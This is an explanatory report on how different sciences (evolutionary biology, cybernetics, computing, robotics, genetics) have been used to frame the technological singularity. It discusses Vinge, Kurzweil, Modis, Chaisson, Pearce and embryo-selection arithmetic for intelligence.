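# Scientific paradigms used to frame the technological singularity

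## What the singularity is and what it means to frame it by a science

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by greater-than-human intelligence. In most versions, people build or become something more intelligent than present-day humans. That intelligence then speeds up invention, including the invention of further intelligence, and life changes so much that past experience is little help in predicting it. Writers disagree about whether the new intelligence would be a machine, an altered human being or a network of both, whether the change would take hours or decades, and whether it could happen at all.

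People also describe the singularity in the terms of different sciences. In biological terms, it is the appearance of a new kind of organism, and in engineering terms, it is a system whose output feeds back into its input and makes the system grow. The choice of science affects which evidence looks relevant. Someone who thinks of intelligence as computation will watch the price of processing power, while someone who thinks intelligence needs a body will watch what robots can do with their hands and may give little weight to cheaper chips.

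### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who did early work on the theory of computing and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on. Later authors often print this as a saying of von Neumann's, but it is Ulam's own summary, and it leaves unclear which of the two friends used the word. Ulam did not put it in quotation marks, though he did for the sentence just before it, which is about the chance that people will lose interest in the scientific questions of the day. The summary also does not mention thinking machines.

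In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, put the two ideas together for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create entities of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

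Vinge argues for a sharp break by analogy. Natural selection tests solutions only as fast as animals live and die, while humans can test many of them in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would open a gap with us comparable to the one between us and other animals. Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity failed to arrive. Hardware performance would begin to level off early in the 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the design work needed for further improvement, and nothing would ever "wake up". In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept to his predicted dates and still called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future.

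### What the accounts have in common

Definitions have multiplied since. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) still finds many in use, most of them compatible and each stressing a different aspect of similar phenomena. Amnon Eden, who co-edited the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), looked for what they share. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), he concludes that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century includes acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

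Acceleration is growth that keeps getting faster, and authors differ over what is growing. Good writes about intelligence, the inventor Ray Kurzweil about computations per second per dollar, and the economist Robin Hanson about economic output. Discontinuity means a turning point beyond which prediction fails. Eden traces this image to black holes rather than mathematics. Nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon, the boundary from which light cannot escape. The turning point may last from a few hours to several decades, depending on the account. Superintelligence is an intelligence so far above the best humans in nearly every intellectual task that an IQ score would no longer mean anything.

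Eden's conclusion depends partly on the word "careful". Ulam's sentence, which Eden treats as the canonical definition, includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but plays down the discontinuity. He measures the rate at which energy flows through each unit of a system's mass, and finds that galaxies, living things and aircraft all belong to one history of rising complexity. On that scale, a mind beyond ours is one more step, no more important than earlier ones. Eden reasonably counts Chaisson among the critics, because an account without a break leaves out what the word "singularity" was meant to name.

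Eden separates two scenarios for who becomes superintelligent, which popular writing tends to conflate. In the artificial intelligence (AI) scenario, software minds overtake humans. In the intelligence amplification (IA) scenario, humans become superintelligent by being closely coupled with computers. Eden remarks that authors usually present the AI scenario as a catastrophe and the IA scenario as a deliverance. Vinge is an exception. He thought IA would be easier to achieve, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, but he warned in 1993 that it could produce "a rather sinister elite". In 2010 he warned that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded".

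### Paradigms and framings

It is tempting to call the biological, computational and other accounts rival "paradigms". Two well-known uses of that word get in the way.

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, made the term "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it broadly for everything to which a scientific community commits itself (theories, values, instruments, techniques, even metaphysics) and narrowly for an exemplar, a solved problem that the community takes as its model. One of Kuhn's examples is Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. An exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and it sets the standard for a good solution. A paradigm lasts until troublesome results pile up and the community loses confidence in it. Its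 successor brings different standards, which makes it difficult to compare the new theory with the old, and some things that the old theory explained may go unexplained for a time.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) uses "paradigm" to mean a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. A paradigm yields exponential growth until it reaches its limit, and then another method replaces it. He counts five in computing: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the fifth to reach its limit by 2019 at the latest and a sixth to follow. He also applies "paradigm shift" to events in the history of life, such as the emergence of a species that makes technology, and estimates that the rate of such shifts doubles about every ten years.

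The two meanings of "paradigm shift" differ in whether the standard of comparison stays the same when one method or theory replaces another. Kurzweil plots 49 calculating machines from the whole twentieth century on a single chart, by speed per thousand dollars, and the chart makes sense only because that measure stays the same from relays to microchips. In Kuhn's revolutions, the standard itself changes. Two people could therefore agree that the singularity will be "a paradigm shift" and mean completely different things.

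Kuhn's sense of "paradigm" also requires more than the literature on the singularity clearly has. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he meant his pattern for the natural sciences. He also described immature fields, in which competing schools argue over fundamentals because they have not united around a solved problem. "Framing" is the safer word. A framing is an account of the singularity that uses the concepts of one science. The term leaves open whether the account is a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, with a scientific community behind it and puzzles solved by using it.

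### Five framings

Four questions are enough to tell the framings apart: what intelligence is, what changes, what drives the change, and what could stop it.

- In the biological framing intelligence is an adaptation of living things, the lineage that carries it changes, selection and lately the deliberate engineering of genes and brains drive the change, and the limits of living tissue or of resources could stop it.
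- The cybernetic framing takes its name from the study of control and feedback in animals and machines: intelligence is a system's capacity to regulate itself, people and their networks come together under a new level of control, positive feedback (a process whose output increases its own rate of growth) drives this, and opposing feedback or plain instability could stop it.
- In the informatic framing intelligence is computation, programs and the hardware beneath them change, machines that design better machines keep the change going, and it stalls if each improvement proves much harder to find than the last.
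- Supporters of the robotic framing tie intelligence to a body that senses and acts; the population of machines changes, growing because robots can build robots, and shortages of energy, materials or manual skill could hold it back.
- In the hybrid framing intelligence belongs to human and machine together, the human being changes, the advantages of closer coupling drive the process, and a narrow connection between brain and computer, or people's reluctance to alter themselves, could end it.

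This report sorts the literature by the science each account borrows from. No published taxonomy appears to use exactly these five headings, and individual authors can fit under more than one. Kurzweil, for example, argues from evolution, measures computation and predicts that people will merge with their machines.

Vinge classifies singularity scenarios by the route to superhuman intelligence. In 1993 he named four: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge (2008), in *Signs of the singularity*, gave five scenarios, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reprinted: AI, IA (intelligence amplification), Biomedical, Internet, and Digital Gaia, in which the world's embedded microprocessors together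 form a superhuman being. By 2010 he had dropped the biomedical scenario, leaving four.

None of these lists contains a separate robotic route. Digital Gaia comes closest, since its 2010 version includes "effectors", devices that act on the physical world. Vinge cites *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, under AI, for its forecast of computing hardware.

Eliezer Yudkowsky divided the field differently in an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He described three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong version of it. The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that technology helps create more technology, so progress speeds up. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, from which one can date future inventions fairly precisely. The core claim of the Event Horizon school is that minds better than ours will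 make the future stranger than any gadget could. In the strong version, the future after them is absolutely unpredictable. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges until it meets physical limits.

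Yudkowsky observed that the schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecast for the year 2099 that extends today's trend in computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts both of the other schools. One holds that the future should be unpredictable by then, and the other that progress should have departed from the old trend long before.

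Three years later, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings from the literature: accelerating change, self-improving technology, intelligence explosion, emergence of superintelligence, prediction horizon, phase transition (a shift to new forms of organisation), complexity disaster (growing interconnection that ends in a crisis), inflexion point (the moment when growth begins to slow) and infinite progress, which few people if any think plausible. His three largest groups are similar to Yudkowsky's schools.

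| Framing | Vinge's routes, 1993 | Vinge's scenarios, 2008 | Nearest of Yudkowsky's schools, 2007 | Nearest of Sandberg's meanings, 2010 | Eden's split, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Biological improvement of the intellect | Biomedical | Accelerating Change | Accelerating change; phase transition | IA |
| Cybernetic | Networks with their users | Internet; Digital Gaia | None of its own | Phase transition; complexity disaster | Neither cleanly |
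| Informatic | Computers that wake up | AI | Intelligence Explosion | Self-improving technology; intelligence explosion; emergence of superintelligence | AI |
| Robotic | None | None; Digital Gaia is nearest | None | None | AI |
| Hybrid | Intimate interfaces | IA | None of its own | None | IA |

The matches in the Yudkowsky and Sandberg columns are loose because both men classify accounts of the singularity by the shape of the change, not the science behind it. A prediction horizon, for example, could follow from any of the five framings. A framing also does not by itself determine how fast change will happen, since two people may both regard intelligence as computation while one expects smooth growth and the other an explosion.

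### Three curves

Arguments about speed mostly concern three kinds of growth, and one equation from Sandberg's survey covers two of them:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the quantity that grows, say the stock of technical knowledge, and X′ is its growth per year. The constant g sets the general pace. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much the existing stock helps produce more.

Take g = 0.1 a year and X = 1 at the start. If φ = 1, growth is proportional to the stock, so X grows exponentially, doubling every 6.9 years for as long as the equation holds. If φ = 0.5, growth rises less than in proportion to the stock, and the first doubling takes about 8 years and the second nearly 12. If φ = 2, growth rises more than in proportion to the stock, and the doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25. Growth is hyperbolic when its doubling time keeps shrinking in this way, so that X reaches infinity in the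 equation at a finite date.

| Exponent | X after 5 years | X after 9 years | X after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| φ = 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| φ = 2 | 2 | 10 | infinite |

The infinity in the last row comes from the solution for φ = 2, which is X = 1/(1 − 0.1t), where t is the number of years. After nine years the denominator is 0.1 and X is 10. The denominator reaches zero at ten years, so X grows without limit as t approaches ten.

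Any exponent above 1 makes X infinite in a finite time, and the date is very sensitive to the exponent. With these starting values, X becomes infinite after 1/(0.1 × (φ − 1)) years, which is 10 years for φ = 2, 20 years for φ = 1.5 and 100 years for φ = 1.1. Yet after the first ten years, X is 2.87 for φ = 1.1 and 2.72 for plain exponential growth. With noisy data, nobody could tell these two curves apart, although only the first has a singularity. This is a reason for caution about any date obtained by fitting a curve to past data.

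Logistic growth, the S-shaped curve, needs a different equation, because it has a ceiling:

X′ = r(K − X)X

K is the ceiling and r is a rate. Sandberg's example is a universe with a limited number of useful facts, in which each new one is harder to find as the supply runs down. With K = 10, r = 0.01 and X again starting at 1, X reaches 2.32 after ten years, not far from the exponential's 2.72. After 22 years X is 5, half the ceiling, and is growing fastest in absolute terms, while the exponential has reached 9. Growth then slows as X approaches 10. Because the early part of the logistic curve looks much like an exponential, critics and enthusiasts can form opposite expectations from the same decades of data.

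An equation that reaches infinity at some date has left out something that becomes important before then, because no real stock of anything becomes infinite. Even information has a bound, and Sandberg estimates that a system of one kilogram and one metre could hold at most around 10^43 bits. He also complains that the word "singularity" has misled people into thinking that the idea depends on a mathematical infinity, and so into dismissing it as unphysical. Kurzweil, for example, says that growth rates would stay finite and that the break would exist only from our limited point of view.

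Several researchers found that human population, for example, had long followed the curve N = C/(T − t), which is the φ = 2 curve written with different letters. T is the date at which population would become infinite. Population has not followed the curve since 1970. People take years to reproduce no matter how many of them there are, and the formula did not account for that.

Some growth theorists respond by allowing only φ = 1, because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, since it assumes that a simplified model must hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also produce infinities at certain points, and physicists still use both away from those points. A hyperbolic model may likewise describe the present and the near future well and then fail. If it does describe them well, some other process must take over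 by the date at which the model reaches infinity. We cannot tell from the equation whether that process will be a ceiling, a collapse or a new kind of growth.

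## The singularity as the next stage of evolution

In one version of the biological framing, technology continues biological evolution and the singularity is the next major step. Life began as single cells. Some of their descendants acquired nervous systems, and one large-brained lineage started to make tools, eventually including computers. People who hold this view expect greater-than-human intelligence to be another step like these, so they look for evidence in both the fossil record and microchip prices.

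On this account, intelligence is an adaptation, a trait that spread because it helped its owners survive and reproduce. Such traits change because individuals differ (variation), some differences help (selection), and offspring inherit them (retention). In technology, engineers try out designs, buyers choose among them, and factories and textbooks preserve what worked. Some writers extend the scheme much further, as David Baker does in *10^500*, where he finds random variation and non-random selection in geology and cosmology as well as in living things and culture.

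### Kurzweil's law, premise by premise

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known argument of this kind. He claims that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially, and his argument relies on several premises that need different kinds of support.

Kurzweil starts from the premise that each stage of evolution supplies the tools for the next. DNA, for example, gave life a digital record of what had worked. Once the basic body plans of animals had settled during the Cambrian period, he argues, organs such as the brain could evolve faster. In his example from technology, engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. By the time he was writing, designers set the high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of detail beneath them. He thinks this accumulation separates human technology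 from the tool use of other animals, whose skill with a tool improves for a while and then abruptly stops improving.

He infers from this that the "returns" of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially. He infers the same about what he calls order, meaning how well the stored information fits a purpose, which in biology is survival. No one has a way to measure order in this sense, and his evidence is about speed and price.

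The next premise is that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in yearly revenue by 2005. This premise fits an industry better than a lineage of animals, because investors can see which product is improving.

The last premise, that a new method replaces each exhausted one, underlies Kurzweil's use of "paradigm shift". His support for it is mostly inductive, since a replacement has appeared four times in computing. The other premises don't guarantee that the fifth will appear on time.

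The history of life is relevant to the singularity only if biological and technological evolution are one continuing process.

Kurzweil also gives the law a mathematical form. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows in proportion to V:

V = c₁W and W′ = c₂V, so W′ = c₁c₂W

This is ordinary exponential growth. To make the growth rate rise, Kurzweil multiplies the right-hand side by N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially on its own. Sandberg saw no reason for spending to grow independently of knowledge, since more knowledge should make the economy richer. If knowledge raised spending at all, the equations would give infinite knowledge at a finite date. In a discussion with Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge, Kurzweil tentatively ruled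 out growth that fast because he thought infinite information unlikely. So even in his own model, whether growth is merely very fast or reaches a mathematical singularity depends on an assumption about spending that can't be settled by appeal to evolution.

### The price of computation

Kurzweil's stronger evidence is his chart of the speed of calculating machines per thousand dollars, which starts with the equipment used in the 1890 United States census. He prefers this measure to transistor counts because it captures every kind of design improvement.

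Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's line bends upwards. By his account, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The formula he fitted to the data implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and a little over one year in 2000.

The chart is good evidence that computing got cheaper at a rising rate through several changes of method. But it covers one industry over one century, and the machines are "famous" ones, so many were probably unusually good for their day. It also measures the price of processing, not intelligence, and Kurzweil acknowledges that powerful enough hardware is necessary for human-level thought but does not guarantee it.

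In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) finds similar curves in other information technologies. He recalls, for example, that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. At a constant pace it would have taken ten thousand years, but the project finished slightly early. This is a fair point against forecasters who extend today's pace in a straight line, though it does not show which technologies will speed up next.

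### Milestones from life to the Web

The other chart ties computers to biology. Kurzweil lists major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and plots how long ago each happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall near a straight line. The time until the next event falls from two billion years for the origin of life to fourteen years for the personal computer.

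Each of these two waits was about half of the time then remaining until the present. The first began with life, roughly four billion years ago, and the second, of fourteen years, began with the personal computer, a little under thirty years before Kurzweil's book. If every wait is half of the time remaining, the events fall at four billion years ago, two billion, one billion and so on, and the waits shrink to nothing at the present. This is hyperbolic growth, with the infinity at whatever date the list is counted back from. A list made the same way in 1900 would have put the infinity in 1900.

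We would expect the straight line on Kurzweil's chart if people remembered recent events in more detail. A writer who picked about the same number of events from the last hundred years, the nine hundred before them, and the nine thousand before those would get such a line even if the pace of change had never altered. Part of the pattern also follows from arithmetic. Every event on the list has already happened, so the wait between one event and the next cannot be longer than the time from the first of them to the present.

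Kurzweil anticipates the objection that he chose events to fit his argument. He replies that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events" and combines fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. The combined dates are more scattered but follow the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis had grouped the events on these lists into 28 clusters, which also show the trend.

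Pooling lists corrects well for one author's quirks but not for a bias that all the authors share, and they were all modern humans interested in how modern humans came about. Sagan's milestones, as Eden reports them, include eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), vertebrates, mammals, primates, the family Hominidae and *Homo sapiens*. Each group is smaller than the one before and still includes humans. In Modis's clusters, every milestone after the asteroid collision that ended the age of the dinosaurs concerns apes or humans, although beetles and orchids also continued to evolve during those 66 million years.

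Still, bias probably does not account for everything. Kurzweil points out that fifty thousand years ago a millennium could pass without much new technology, and archaeologists have not overlooked inventions from that period on the scale of the printing press. The milestone chart supports the modest claim that human invention has sped up. It gives much weaker support to the claim that progress has followed a single smooth law from the first cells to the Web, and it does not justify predicting a date for the singularity.

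### Modis reads the record differently

Modis drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same events. According to Sandberg, Modis assumed that a milestone adds complexity in inverse proportion to the wait for the next one, so a milestone followed by a hundred-year wait adds ten times as much as one followed by a thousand-year wait. He found that a logistic curve best fitted the running total, with the present about halfway along, where growth is fastest. On this reading, complexity will grow more and more slowly from now on.

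Kurzweil re-plotted the data and concluded from them that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every ten years. In 2006, Modis criticized Kurzweil's methods and questioned both the independence of the data and the general assumption that technological growth is accelerating.

Neither Modis nor Kurzweil had a separate measurement of complexity that could show whether change is slowing or accelerating. Modis calculates complexity from the time between milestones, and Kurzweil plots those times directly. The most recent milestone is a particular problem because nobody knows how long it will be until the next one, and a slowing curve and an accelerating one would diverge at the recent end of the record.

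Kurzweil has a general answer to people who expect growth to level off. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until food and space run out, but he argues that an evolutionary process draws on "relatively unbounded" resources: the tools left by its own earlier stages, and a changing environment that keeps supplying new options. He accepts that matter and energy impose physical limits, but doesn't expect these to constrain growth for a couple of centuries. He and Modis therefore both accept a ceiling but disagree about how far away it is, and a list of past milestones is poor evidence for its distance.

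Others have tried similar exercises. According to Sandberg, Gerald Hawkins derived an equation for great shifts in human thinking from five data points, and its dates converge on 2053. Robert Aunger studied how systems gained new ways of controlling energy and also found shrinking gaps between transitions. But he thought the gaps had stopped shrinking over the last century, which would rule out a singularity.

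### Energy instead of milestones

Eric Chaisson's measure of energy flow per unit of mass does not require choosing milestones. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, calls it energy rate density and calculates it for everything from galaxies to cars. An adult who weighs 70 kilograms and eats 2,700 kilocalories a day uses about 130 watts, or roughly 2 watts per kilogram. The Sun's output is far greater, but its mass is so large that its energy rate density is only 0.0002 watts per kilogram.

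| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way today | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Adult human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Humanity as a whole, by the mass of its people | 50 |
| Car | 100 |
| Modern jet aircraft | about 3,000 |

The values rise increasingly steeply when plotted against when each kind of system appeared. They also rise within human history. Chaisson estimates 3 watts per kilogram for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago, 10 for the first farmers and 200 for people in the most developed countries today.

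Chaisson concludes from these figures that change has accelerated, but not that the coming step is special. He thinks something will inevitably replace humanity as the most complex system known, and calls this "quite ordinary". He is also sceptical of forecasts, because chance always plays a part in evolution.

Anyone can check Chaisson's measure, but it is doubtful that it measures complexity. A car scores higher than a human brain, and so does riding a bicycle (20 watts per kilogram). Cutting trees (8) scores higher than playing the violin (5). His numbers therefore cannot show that a mind beyond ours would be just another step, because a machine able to design its successors may differ from a jet engine in a way that watts per kilogram do not measure.

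### What would count as a major step

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry offered a stricter test in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). As Sandberg describes their transitions, smaller units merge into a larger one, keep their differences and often come to depend on the whole. Cells formed bodies, for example, and animals formed societies. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also looked for new ways of storing and passing on information. Human language is the most recent on their list.

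The singularity seems to fit one of the two criteria better than the other. Computers are plausible candidates under the first because they store and transmit information in a new way. The merging criterion is harder to satisfy. A software mind that simply took over from humanity would not qualify, because nothing would have merged. A close union of people and machines might qualify, as might a network that bound people into one organism (Valentin Turchin's "metasystem transition" is a related idea from cybernetics). The theory identifies a kind of event, but it provides no timetable and no basis for judging whether such events come faster and faster.

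Vinge had long thought that the best precedent in the fossil record for the singularity was the rise of humans, which the other animals could not have understood. By 2010 he had come to prefer the Cambrian explosion, the relatively sudden appearance of a great variety of complex animals about half a billion years ago. The new analogy changes the forecast from one species pulling ahead of the rest to many new forms appearing together. Vinge thought this could happen if several routes to superhuman intelligence succeeded at once, producing as much variety in decades as the Cambrian did in millions of years.

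He left open whether this variety would appear or whether the first new minds would block the others. He also asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era, and thought the answer might matter more than anything else for long-term optimism. In biology, selection usually works on organisms or genes that reproduce separately. The equivalent unit is not obvious for programs that can copy, merge and rewrite themselves. It could be the single copy, the design, or the company that runs it, and the prediction that selection will continue is vague until the unit is specified.

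### Selection has no goal, and engineers do

Natural selection favours whatever reproduces well in present conditions, which is often something simple. Bacteria have flourished for billions of years without brains, and many parasites have lost organs that their ancestors had. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 to 25 per cent of its energy, and Chaisson suggests that this energy demand may limit how large brains can become. He finds a general drift towards complexity in the history of the universe, but insists that the arrow of time does not point towards anything in particular, including humans.

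Kurzweil can reply that his law requires only that useful results accumulate and make later results easier to reach, not that selection aim at anything. He calls this "indirection" in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*: evolution produced humans, humans produced technology, and humans now use technology to produce more of it. The reply explains why change might speed up, but not why faster change should lead to greater intelligence, when most lineages on Earth, the only planet we can examine, have done without it.

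A harder problem for the framing is that engineers can plan ahead. Mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs, while an engineer proposes a change because she expects it to help, and can drop it if a calculation shows that it won't. She also passes what she learns directly to her students. Chaisson calls this kind of cultural inheritance "decidedly Lamarckian", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits acquired during their lives.

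Kurzweil writes that the emergence of a tool-making species started a new evolutionary process, in which human ingenuity and shifting markets supply the variety that mutation supplies in nature. But if the source of variation and the means of inheritance both changed at that point, there is no biological reason for the smooth trend from cells to computers to stay smooth. Vinge's argument for a sharp break also rests on the difference between foresight and natural selection. Foresight makes rapid change more plausible, but it also makes the evolutionary record less useful for predicting that change.

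### A recent argument from evolution

In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), Zeki Doruk Erden describes the singularity as a continuation of the accelerating rise in complexity that began with life. Like Kurzweil, he thinks that biology and technology both advance by reusing what already works to build something at a higher level, but he uses this idea to criticize current machines, which Kurzweil does not.

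Erden's main complaint is that neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind current AI, do not accumulate knowledge the way evolution does. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to fit the data. If engineers train it on one task and then another, the new adjustments can erase what it learned from the first. The network has room for both tasks, since it can learn them when trained on both together. Evolution tends to keep its core processes and recombine them, a point Erden takes from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in embryonic growth produce new kinds of body. He concludes that the current type of AI has no path to a singularity, and proposes systems that build new skills from stored, reusable parts. Such a system would form a better model of the world, which would help it act more effectively, learn more, and improve the model further.

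This appeal to biology is more useful than a trend line drawn through milestones, because people can look for its proposed mechanism in actual machines. However, the conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Erden shows a weakness in how a single network learns over time, but improvement could also come from a succession of networks, with each generation helping people design and train the next, and papers, code and data carrying the knowledge across. Technology has always accumulated this way, without any single tool retaining the knowledge, and by Erden's account it has been accelerating since at least the Industrial Revolution.

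## Smarter humans by biological means

Biology can also be a means of reaching the singularity. Kurzweil and Erden use evolution to explain why greater-than-human intelligence should appear, and they look for it in machines. Other writers want to use genetics and medicine to make people more intelligent. Their superintelligence would be an improved human being, and their argument doesn't depend on a law about the history of life.

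On this view, intelligence is a heritable trait of brains. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait among people that is associated with genetic differences. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) take the heritability of IQ to be between 60 and 80 per cent in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. Parents can raise a heritable trait by selecting among embryos, and geneticists can try to raise it by editing genes. Drugs are another option, but their benefits wear off and don't accumulate.

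### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

The philosopher David Pearce (2012) argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that biology could also produce an intelligence explosion. He describes people who edit their own genomes with the help of software, become more intelligent, use that intelligence to design better edits, and repeat the process.

The intelligence explosion he describes would require adults to change the DNA in their own body cells, so that one person could go through many rounds of changes in a lifetime. Parents who choose or alter their children's genes would also raise intelligence, but over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", which he considers too slow to count as a singularity.

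The argument holds only if gene editing can improve a brain that has already grown. Pearce's example is a 1999 experiment in which Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they were born with the extra gene. Treating an adult would mean getting the gene into billions of neurons that are already connected, and some of the genes that matter for intelligence have probably had most of their effect by adulthood.

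These "Doogie mice" were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person who copied their genetic change could add a variant of a different gene to dull pain. He admits that the complications would soon multiply, but he trusts software to handle them. In a reply printed with Pearce's essay, the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh is doubtful because his own field once tried something similar. In the 1980s roboticists built simple behaviours, tested them, and added more complex ones on top. The second layer caused errors in the first, and by the fourth layer the side effects had outgrown the original work. He suspects that people who edit themselves would spend all their time on repairs.

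Testing is a bigger problem. Pearce concedes that proper trials would take decades because humans live so long, and that controlled comparisons are very hard because everyone except an identical twin is genetically unique. His experimenters would therefore test their edits in computer simulations. Nourbakhsh answers that a simulator would miss side effects unless it matched the real world, and nobody has a simulator close to that for a whole human being. If he is right, the biological explosion could not happen without a computing breakthrough that might well cause a singularity by itself.

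Each gain in intelligence must also speed up the next one. Pearce predicts "an exponential growth of genomic rewrites", but the number of edits does not measure intelligence, and later improvements may be harder to find than early ones. He also expects most participants to rely on easy tools without mastering the genetic code. The pace of improvement would then depend on the people who write the tools, and making the users smarter would do little to speed it up.

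Pearce's scenario also depends on people editing themselves without permission, because he thinks ethics committees would reject most formal proposals. He expects governments to regulate self-editing but leaves open how far they would succeed. Private experimenters might well escape the law, but without experimental controls or shared records, the next experimenter would learn very little from them.

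Pearce acknowledges that people can copy, edit and test software far faster than genes. He still expects superintelligence to come from living tissue because he believes that digital computers are not conscious and that a full superintelligence would have to be conscious. He may be right about consciousness, but a machine might still invent things without feeling anything, and most accounts of the singularity require only the invention. His improved humans would also have chips and brain–computer interfaces, so they would eventually belong as much to the hybrid framing as to this one.

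### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

Choosing among embryos is slower than Pearce's scheme, but companies already sell it. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated what parents would gain by implanting the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Suppose that the genetic values of a couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is

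1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points.

The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), which reports their table, calls 7.5 a conservative choice. Given a population standard deviation of 15 IQ points, the number follows if genes account for half of the variance in IQ and half of that genetic variance lies between siblings: 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5.

This result requires a perfect predictor. A real score captures only part of the genetic differences, so the scores of sibling embryos differ less than their true values do. If the score explains a share r² of the variance in IQ, the standard deviation of the scores among one couple's embryos is 15 × √(r²/2). In the 2019 test by Karavani and colleagues, r² was 0.043, which gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points instead of 7.5.

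| Embryos | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with the 2019 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.1 |

Karavani and colleagues checked the theory by simulating embryos from the genomes of young Greek men, paired at random. They found an average gain of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the typical number in an IVF cycle. Extra embryos help little, because going from ten to a thousand only about doubles the gain. A better score helps more, though r² must quadruple to double the gain.

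Individual results also vary widely around the average. In one of their examples, the score explains 15 per cent of the variance, and the score and the parents' own IQs together account for all the heritable variation. Parents of average IQ who choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos can then expect a child with an IQ of 106, with a 95 per cent range of 88 to 125. About one in four such children would fall below the population average.

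Polygenic scores have improved since. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, estimates that parents could gain at most about 6 IQ points from ten embryos. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, puts the maximum at 9, assuming that common variants explain about a third of the variance. Herasight, a screening company, claims a gain of 6 to 9 points with its own predictor, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

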